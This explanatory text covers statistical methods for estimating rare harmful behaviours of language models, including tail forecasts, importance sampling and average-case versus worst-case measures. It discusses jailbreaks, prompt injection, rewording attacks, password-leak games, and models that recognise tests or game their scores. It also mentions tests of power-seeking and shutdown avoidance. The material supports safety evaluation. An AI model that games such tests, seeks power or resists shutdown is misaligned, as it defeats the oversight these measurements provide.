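Animals also have responses that work well in ordinary environments and badly in others. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call such an egg a supernormal stimulus, because it provokes a stronger response than anything in nature. A preference for larger eggs does little harm when every egg in the nest is roughly normal in size. A biologist who tested only natural eggs could discover the preference, but would not learn how far it extends.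 Tinbergen's experiments resemble a search that isn't restricted to plausible contexts.

Brood parasites resemble attackers. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, and the chick pushes out the other eggs. It then begs with calls so rapid that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers feed it as if it were one. Cuckoos didn't plan this strategy. It evolved through natural selection among many variations over many generations, which amounts to a very large search. The hosts change too, and some have become good at recognizing and rejecting foreign eggs, so the worst environment for a host today may not be the worst later.

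An evolutionary trap can arise without an opponent, when the environment changes and an old cue starts to mislead animals. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown color and dimpled glass resemble a very large female. A list of plausible environments based on the beetles' past would have left out the bottles, just as past conversations leave out the contexts that a new product will create.

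## Forecasting rare failures from a limited sample

A search can find bad contexts without showing how common they are, and $n$ tests without a failure only put an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A tester who knows the elicitation probability in each context has more information than whether each output failed, even if none did. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 contexts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 contexts. A tester who draws one output per context will probably see no failures in either sample, but the trend suggests that a larger sample would include contexts with even higher elicitation probabilities.

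### Extending a line beyond the sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They forecast the tail quantile $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one context in $n$ exceeds:

$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\big(r(c) \ge Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

If a model will receive $n$ contexts drawn from the distribution $D$, $Q(n)$ is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability among them. The method has five steps.

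1. Draw $m$ contexts from $D$ and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ in each.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score stands for about one context in 1,000, and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and the logarithms of these frequencies.
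5. Extend the line to a frequency of $1/n$, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The score rises with $p$, from −2.2 at $p = 0.0001$ to −1.5 at 0.01 and 0.37 at 0.5. The resulting probability stays between 0 and 1 however far the line extends.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 contexts the tenth highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$, the highest is $10^{-4}$, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line. The tenth highest has a score of −2.63 and the highest has a score of −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in $n$. Adding 0.41 to the score multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds, so the exponent of ten shrinks from −6 to −4, then to −2.67, and so on.

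| One context in | Exponent of ten | $Q(n)$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 | Sample |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 | Sample |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The tester forecasts that the most dangerous of 100,000 contexts will elicit the behavior 1.7% of the time, although no context in the sample elicited it more than 0.01% of the time.

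Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. The behavior frequency is the share of contexts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, so in the example one context in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output shows the behavior when the model answers each of $n$ contexts once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - r(c_i)\big).$$

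In the example, adding up the whole tail gives a total risk of about 10% for 100,000 contexts, six times the risk from the worst context alone.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel family. Far out in a Gumbel tail, the share of scores above a value falls exponentially as the value rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove that a given model's scores have such a tail.

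### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers divided them into small evaluation sets and much larger deployment sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which they could calculate without sampling outputs.

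They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample. Ordinary contexts therefore largely determine its forecasts for extreme ones. The table shows the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so 1 means forecasts were off by a factor of ten on average.

| Quantity | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
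| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In its summary, Anthropic highlights that 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. Across all the settings for the highest elicitation probability, 72% were that close. The method is therefore usually quite good, but the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude implies that the other 28% of forecasts were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

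The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model too early. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by only 0.08.

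The researchers also tested more realistic behaviors on a smaller scale. They sampled at least 100 full outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.18, in cases where no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a company would most need a forecast.

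Such forecasts can also help someone searching for failures decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. This led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

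### When the tail bends or breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions that the forecast depends on. The tail has to stay straight out to the rarest contexts in deployment, and the sample has to include the kinds of context that will score highest there. A small sample can miss a rare kind of context by chance, even when it is drawn from the right distribution.

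They split the error of the forecast for the highest deployment score into three terms and a remainder:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

The rank term $T$ comes from not knowing how rare each sampled score is. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 might be exceeded by one in 300 contexts or by one in 5,000, but the method always assumes one in 1,001. On average, this makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. If a model's true tail followed the line in the example above, and the sample size were 1,000, the average forecast score for 10,000 contexts would correspond to an elicitation probability of about 0.5% instead of the correct 0.2%. A different formula for placing the scores can remove this bias, but the random error remains even if the tail is perfectly straight.

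The curvature term $C$ depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line in the far tail, and too low if they rise faster. Guo and colleagues faced the same problem with straight reaction norms in sorghum, but here the forecast always lies outside the sampled range.

The occupancy term $G$ is positive when the deployment set contains a rare, risky kind of context that the sample missed. Srivastava's rare triggers are an extreme case. If one context in 5,000 is of the risky kind, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 deployment contexts will contain about 20. When the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary contexts, and the forecast can be far too low.

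Schwarzer and Niekum tested whether this matters for real prompts, using messages from the WildChat collection whose metadata marks them as toxic. They derived their risk score from the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60.

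The method's average forecast was too high for several other scores from WildChat, including response length. For a closely related measure of offensive words, it was too low with 1,000 sampled prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A tester therefore can't correct the forecast by adding the same margin every time.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

A better forecasting formula won't help if common contexts contain no information about a rare kind of context. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of contexts into a small sample and a large deployment set, use the sample to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

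A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In one experiment without protection against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of the unwanted behavior rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets each score influence the weights only when this would lower the score. It also penalizes changes to the model's behavior on ordinary prompts.

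The researchers first tested the method on a game in which users try to get the model to reveal a password in its system prompt. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held out of training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank to roughly an eighth of its original size. Training directly against leaks reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, although both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about the same amount.

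In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the researchers just trained the agent to perform better. When they also corrected the forecasts in both methods, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. In the first runs on toxic WildChat messages, the trained models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the apparent improvement in the forecasts as evidence. A version of the training that changed the model as little as possible kept its replies normal and reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts.

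Whether this generalizes is an open question. The researchers trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and tested them on new examples of the kinds of context used in training. In one version of the password game, the samples contained only mild attacks and the deployment sets contained other kinds. The training still worked, but it had used examples of those other kinds. Such training seems unlikely to make a model predictable in kinds of context that the training left out. A model might also learn to lower its score without behaving better. The score covered only the first token, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies. The original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

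### Importance sampling over contexts

Instead of extrapolating from common contexts, a tester can deliberately oversample dangerous ones and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester draws contexts from a new distribution $D'$ and weights each result by how much more or less common the context is under the original $D$:

$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[r(c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D'}\!\left[\frac{D(c)}{D'(c)}\, r(c)\right].$$

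Suppose a model fails if and only if a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one context in a million. A thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. If the tester instead samples so that half the contexts contain the phrase, about 500 of 1,000 tests will fail. Each failure has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 0.000002$, so the estimate is $500 \times 0.000002 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million, which is the true failure rate.

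This turns the result of a search into an estimate of an average-case rate, but the tester has to know the probability of each context under $D$. No one has a formula for that probability when the contexts are real users' messages. The estimate will also usually be too low if the new distribution rarely or never produces some kind of failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this kind of estimation for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small transformers of one, two and four layers, and artificial contexts made of independently drawn tokens so that they could calculate every context's probability. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion contexts through each model to establish the true frequencies, then selected tokens with frequencies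 between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

Two versions of importance sampling both beat ordinary sampling. One treated each position in the context separately and favored tokens that made the target output more likely. The other changed one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that jointly made the target more likely. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, presumably because interactions between tokens mattered more in the larger models.

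### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling still requires the tester to find failures, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given code would take far too much computation. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that code as $2^{-256}$ without any search.

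They therefore also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers just before the model chooses a token. Their best method of this kind splits each list into two parts that both affect whether the model chooses the target token, then combines every observed first part with every observed second part. About 65,000 real contexts thus give 4.3 billion artificial combinations. If one context in 1,000 has a favorable first part and one in 1,000 has a favorable second part, the method can infer that about one in a million has both, even if no context in the sample did.

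This inference is correct only if the two parts are independent. The parts are chosen to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme at the same time. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

The ranking of methods depends partly on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton used a loss that penalizes a tenfold underestimate about five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives when it finds no failure, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in practice wouldn't have those probabilities. They propose a loss that remains finite at zero and lets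 the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimator on similar small models. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round. If each round keeps half, 20 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of combining parts could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The new method's accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's internal states.

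All of this evidence comes from tiny models and single tokens. It shows that researchers can estimate how likely a failure is without having observed one, but dangerous behavior in deployed models usually involves long outputs or many steps.

### Importance sampling over outputs

A tester also needs a way to estimate elicitation probabilities in a single context when those probabilities are too small to show up in a few hundred outputs. Jones and colleagues' method takes such probabilities as input, so they usually measured the probability of one particular sentence instead.

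Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to this problem. They started with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one output by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 outputs at random. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output.

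| Model | Single output | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will probably produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 outputs, so the rise from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that the model usually complies. With few outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 outputs per request, it gave harmful answers to more of them.

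Errors by the automatic judge could explain some of these results. But if the judge wrongly labeled outputs as harmful equally often for every model, such errors could account for at most the 17.9% seen with Olmo-3-7B, and most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B would be real.

Sampling 10,000 outputs for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sampled from a proposal model, an altered version of the target that produces harmful outputs more often. They then weighted each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. If $p(y \mid c)$ is the target's probability of output $y$, $q(y \mid c)$ is the proposal's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ outputs is

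$$\hat r(c) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\, h(y_i).$$

An output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target therefore counts only a thousandth as much. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful output that the target can. It should also stay similar to the target, because otherwise a few outputs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

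The method's estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. About 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and the reduction in outputs was largest where the behavior was rarest. But the researchers tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

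Estimates that require less computation made it possible to measure how much wording affects rare behavior. Another language model wrote 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to make them more effective. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite. Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful outputs sooner.

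These changes would be nearly invisible in the rewording studies described earlier, which measured accuracy. A rise in the failure rate from one in a million to one in 1,000 hardly affects average accuracy, but over a million requests it means about 1,000 failures instead of one. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a request that people can word in many ways.

A sample of many wordings can be a better guide. If a share $F(\tau)$ of contexts has an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new contexts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated this share from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. They split the rewrites at random, so most requests probably had wordings in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of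 requests already sampled, but much weaker evidence about new requests.

### Why attackers break the forecast

All these methods need a fixed context distribution. For ordinary use, a company could draw its sample from recent conversations, as Deployment Simulation does, and accept some error as users' habits change. The rates of rare failures are much more sensitive to such changes than averages are. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different tail quantiles at a large enough $n$.

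In the example with 1,000 sampled contexts, suppose one context in 100,000 is replaced by an attack that works 90% of the time. A new sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such attack, so the tester would probably still forecast that the highest probability among a million contexts is about 0.065. About ten of the million contexts would be attacks, so the actual highest probability would be at least 0.9.

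Failures are harder to forecast when an attacker adapts, choosing each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. The attempts are then not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so their number is a poor predictor of how far into the tail the attacker will get. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. They suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. This could reveal a growing problem, but it might come too late if even one failure is unacceptable.

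Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution so wide that it gives every possible context at least a tiny probability. Since $R(D)$ is at least $D(c)\,r(c)$ for any context $c$,

$$r(c) \le \frac{R(D)}{D(c)}.$$

If a context has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the wide distribution, showing that $R(D)$ is below $10^{-22}$ would prove that the context's elicitation probability is below 1%, even if an attacker chose it. But a uniform distribution over contexts of 1,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about $10^{-5{,}000}$, and the experiments on small transformers went no lower than $10^{-9}$. Such a guarantee would require bounding probabilities far too small for sampling to estimate, so it would have to come from understanding how the network computes its outputs.

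## How average-case and worst-case descriptions compare

The average-case rate and the worst-case value each reduce the function $r(c)$ to one number. A tester who has measured one well may know very little about the other.

| | Average-case rate $R(D)$ | Worst-case value $W(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester must specify | How often each context occurs | Which contexts to allow |
| What the number leaves out | Which contexts cause the failures, and how bad the worst one is | How often anyone meets the worst context, and what happens in all the others |
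| Method of estimation | Random sampling from $D$ | Search, then fresh outputs from the worst contexts found |
| Reasons it may come out too low | The sample lacks rare or dangerous contexts, or the model recognizes the test | The search missed a worse context |
| Reasons it may come out too high | The sample has too many difficult prompts | The tester kept the highest of many noisy estimates |

The two numbers do constrain each other a little. If every context in $D$ also belongs to $S$, $R(D)$ can't exceed $W(S)$. A proof that $W(S)$ is below one in a million would therefore cover every product that stays within $S$, but a search gives only a lower bound on $W(S)$. Conversely, an average-case rate limits how common bad contexts can be. By Markov's inequality,

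$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\big(r(c) \ge t\big) \le \frac{R(D)}{t}.$$

If the average-case rate is one in 10,000, at most one context in 1,000 can have an elicitation probability of 10% or more. Ordinary users should therefore rarely encounter such a context, but an attacker needs to find only one.

*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing systems that generate language, associates averages with performance and worst cases with safety. This is a decent rule of thumb, but it doesn't fit every harm. Much of the harm from sycophancy and made-up facts comes from how often they occur, so a rate per reply describes them well.

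### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A fails in one of 10,000 ordinary uses and 10% of the time in the worst context found for it. Model B fails in one of 1,000,000 ordinary uses and 90% of the time in its worst context. If there are 10 million ordinary uses and $m$ attacks, all in the worst context found, the expected numbers of failures are

$$F_A = 1{,}000 + 0.1m, \qquad F_B = 10 + 0.9m.$$

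They are equal when $0.8m = 990$, or at about 1,238 attacks.

| Attacks | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,010 | 100 |
| 1,238 | 1,124 | 1,124 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,010 |

B is the better choice below the crossing point and A above it, so neither model is better in general, as with Lewontin's crossing curves. The crossing point is at about one attack in 8,000 uses, so a company would need a fairly good estimate of how often people attack its product to choose between them.

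So far an adversarial failure counts the same as an ordinary one. If each is $s$ times as harmful, the crossing point moves to

$$m = \frac{990}{0.8\,s} \approx \frac{1{,}238}{s}.$$

It falls to 124 attacks for $s = 10$ and to about 12 for $s = 100$. With $s = 1{,}000$, two attacks are enough to make A the better choice. Estimates of $s$ could easily differ by a factor of 100, for instance when the ordinary failure is a rude reply and the adversarial one is help with a weapon. The comparison may then depend more on the estimate of harm than on either measured failure rate.

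The example also assumes that every successful attack adds harm. But some attackers need only one success, such as a working set of instructions, and can keep trying until they get it. After 44 attempts in A's worst context, an attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success. A's lower worst-case value then provides almost no protection, and B looks better again because it fails less in ordinary use. A's advantage returns if the company blocks people after a few failed attempts.

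### When an average is enough

The case for averages is strongest when failures are small and repairable. If each failure does about the same harm, the total harm over $n$ uses is that amount times $nR(D)$. The worst context then matters only in proportion to how often it occurs, and effort spent on a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would do more good elsewhere. A company can also check an average-case forecast against real use after release. OpenAI argues that Deployment Simulation lets testers cover more kinds of behavior by simulating more conversations, without writing a new test for each kind.

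Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* gives a precise version of the condition. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and so care only about average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

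In his formal definition, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change total utility. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can use new data to retrain it, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose, compared with an aligned system, no more than a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

For example, suppose the constant is 1, each decision can cost at most \$1, and the latency is 1,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the bound on the total loss is \$1 million, or \$1 per decision, which guarantees nothing because that is already the maximum. After 10 billion decisions, the bound is \$100 million, or one cent per decision. The bound per decision shrinks because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$.

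Christiano's argument is about training, but a tester can use the same condition to judge when $R(D)$ is an adequate summary. Standard theory supports the bound for simpler learning problems, those with a convex loss. He admits that researchers usually can't prove much like this for neural networks, and he relies on heuristic reasons to expect something similar.

A system can be unsafe overall even if each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand tiny steps, none of which people understand. A tester who can't recognize failures will record a low average-case failure rate however many there are.

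### When one failure is too many

Christiano treats handling catastrophes as the rest of the alignment problem, and he says it is harder to formulate. His bound shows why the low-stakes argument doesn't extend to catastrophes. If one decision could cost a billion dollars, the bound would permit a loss of \$10 million on each of the same 10 billion decisions. Retraining after the first failure doesn't help if that failure was irreversible.

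A defender of averages could reply that the tester should weight each failure by its harm $h(c)$ and report

$$\sum_c D(c)\,r(c)\,h(c).$$

This is a good reply in principle, since a large enough $h(c)$ makes even a very rare failure dominate the sum. But the tester has to estimate the probability of events that will almost never appear in the sample. Suppose a failure would cost a billion dollars and no failures occur in 100,000 random tests. The rule of three bounds the failure rate at three in 100,000, so the expected loss could still be as high as \$30,000 per use. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can estimate these probabilities, and people who accept the weighted sum may still prefer to search for failures directly.

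How much evidence the tester needs depends on the stakes. Kaur defines a loss ratio $L$, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The best policy is to release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most $1/L$. If those odds start at $O_0$, a clean test result has to multiply them by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

or less. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay needs $\tau = 0.01$. If the unsafe model fails at a rate of 1% and the acceptable one at half that rate, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean tests. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes 92,097.

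The number of tests needed is roughly $2\ln(1/\tau)/p$, where $p$ is the unsafe model's failure rate. Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests, while making the failure 100 times as rare multiplies it by 100. High stakes alone therefore don't make testing impractical, but the failures with the highest stakes may also be extremely rare.

The other strong reason to care about worst cases is that an attacker can reuse a context that works. A context that ordinary users would send once in a trillion conversations can become common within a day if someone posts it online. Angell and colleagues add that tests must cover rare outputs as well as rare inputs.

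### If every model can be broken

One objection to worst-case measurement is that every model fails badly somewhere, so the result is always the same. There is good evidence for the premise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

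Kaur's framework makes the objection precise. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. Finding a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $q_1/q_0$. If both probabilities are 0.9, the search provides no evidence whether or not it finds a failure. If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, finding none divides the odds by nine. An attack success rate alone therefore can't show whether the search distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones.

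Kaur warns against counting every prompt in such a search as a separate test. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, the whole sequence is one trial. An independent repeat would need a fresh start, preferably with a different person.

The best reply to the objection is to measure how much effort it takes to find a failure. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This is one pair of models and one category of harm, biological misuse, so it doesn't establish a general trend. But it shows that models with the same worst-case value can differ greatly in how long they take to jailbreak, which matters when attackers have limited time.

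Other measurements fix the number of attempts and report how often attackers succeed within it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will succeed against each of 54 models. For chemical weapons, the chance is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

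The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The table extends these figures to other numbers of attacks on the unrealistic assumption that all attacks are independent and equally effective. Only the row for 15 attacks contains measurements.

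| Attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 17% |
| 15 | 2.3% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The models are easy to tell apart at 15 attacks but indistinguishable at 10,000. Results at a single budget can also mislead if the models' curves cross, as happened with two models when Angell and colleagues drew more outputs per request. It is better to report success over a range of budgets.

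Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a different solution. They point out that results from attacks are often specific to one model and hard to put on a shared scale, while models that pass or fail nearly everything on a fixed benchmark look alike. Their method searches for prompts that the model passes about half the time. It places models and prompts on one scale using the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

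$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the prompt's difficulty. A test's information about $\theta$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the prompts near the middle are about 25 times as informative.

Wang and colleagues set the scale by giving each prompt to nine reference models 40 times. When a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing prompts, a search adds prompts that combine simple requests with features that make them harder, such as role-play or a persuasive rebuttal. This seems a good way to compare models on one kind of behavior, such as refusing harmful requests.

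The Rasch model assumes that the difference between two language models' log-odds of passing is the same for every prompt, which would make their reaction norms parallel and their ranking constant. Models A and B violate this assumption if their norms cross between ordinary prompts and a shared attack. A tester who wants to detect such reversals needs to check how well the Rasch model fits, or keep separate scales for different kinds of context.

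### Measures between the average and the worst case

Several standard measures keep some information about how common contexts are while giving more weight to bad ones. The worst-group rate divides contexts into groups $g$, such as languages or products, and takes the highest group average:

$$\max_g R(D_g).$$

Conditional value at risk is the mean of $r(c)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of contexts:

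$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D) = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\big[\max(r(c)-t,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Distributionally robust risk is the highest average-case rate over all context distributions $D'$ within a stated distance $\tau$ of $D$, here the total variation distance:

$$\max_{D' :\, \mathrm{TV}(D',D)\le \tau} R(D').$$

The probability of any failure in $n$ independent uses is

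$$1 - \big(1-R(D)\big)^n.$$

The average and the worst case can differ a lot, as they do for the homework helper that sometimes agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its three contexts had elicitation probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60, and shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, so its average probability was 0.024 and its worst case was 0.60.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average-case rate | 0.024 |
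| Distributionally robust risk, $\tau = 0.05$ | 0.054 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 0.20 |
| Worst group, with the companion app as the other group | 0.33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.60 |
| Any failure in 100 uses | 0.91 |

For the robust risk, the most harmful change within the allowed distance moves five percentage points of use from the safest context to the worst one. For the conditional value at risk, the worst 5% is the 1% of contexts at 0.60 plus another 4% at 0.10. This measure equals the average-case rate when $\alpha$ is 1 and approaches the worst-case value among contexts that $D$ includes as $\alpha$ falls toward 0.

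If no context is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, the highest possible rate is the conditional value at risk with $\alpha = 1/k$. For $k = 20$, this is 0.20, compared with the earlier bound of 0.48.

The tester needs repeated outputs to get this benefit. With one output per context, each context's result is 0 or 1, and the worst 5% of results would again average 0.48.

The probability of at least one failure is a suitable measure when the first failure does nearly all the damage, but it depends heavily on the number of uses, $n$. In 10,000 ordinary uses, it is 63% for model A and 1% for model B. In 10 million, it is above 99.9% for both, so it no longer distinguishes the two models even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

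### When the contexts respond to the model

All these measures except the worst-case value start from a fixed $D$. But attackers choose their prompts according to what works, so the distribution depends on the model. If $\theta$ now stands for the model a company releases, the rate it will observe is

$$\sum_c D_\theta(c)\,r_\theta(c).$$

Changing the model changes both factors. Statisticians call this performative prediction, where acting on a prediction changes the outcome, as when drivers take another road because of a traffic forecast.

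Suppose attackers can use role-play or translation into another language, and a company has the resources for only one of three training programs. The table shows how often each attack would succeed after each program.

| Training | Role-play | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Against role-play only | 5% | 40% |
| Against translation only | 40% | 5% |
| Against both | 20% | 20% |

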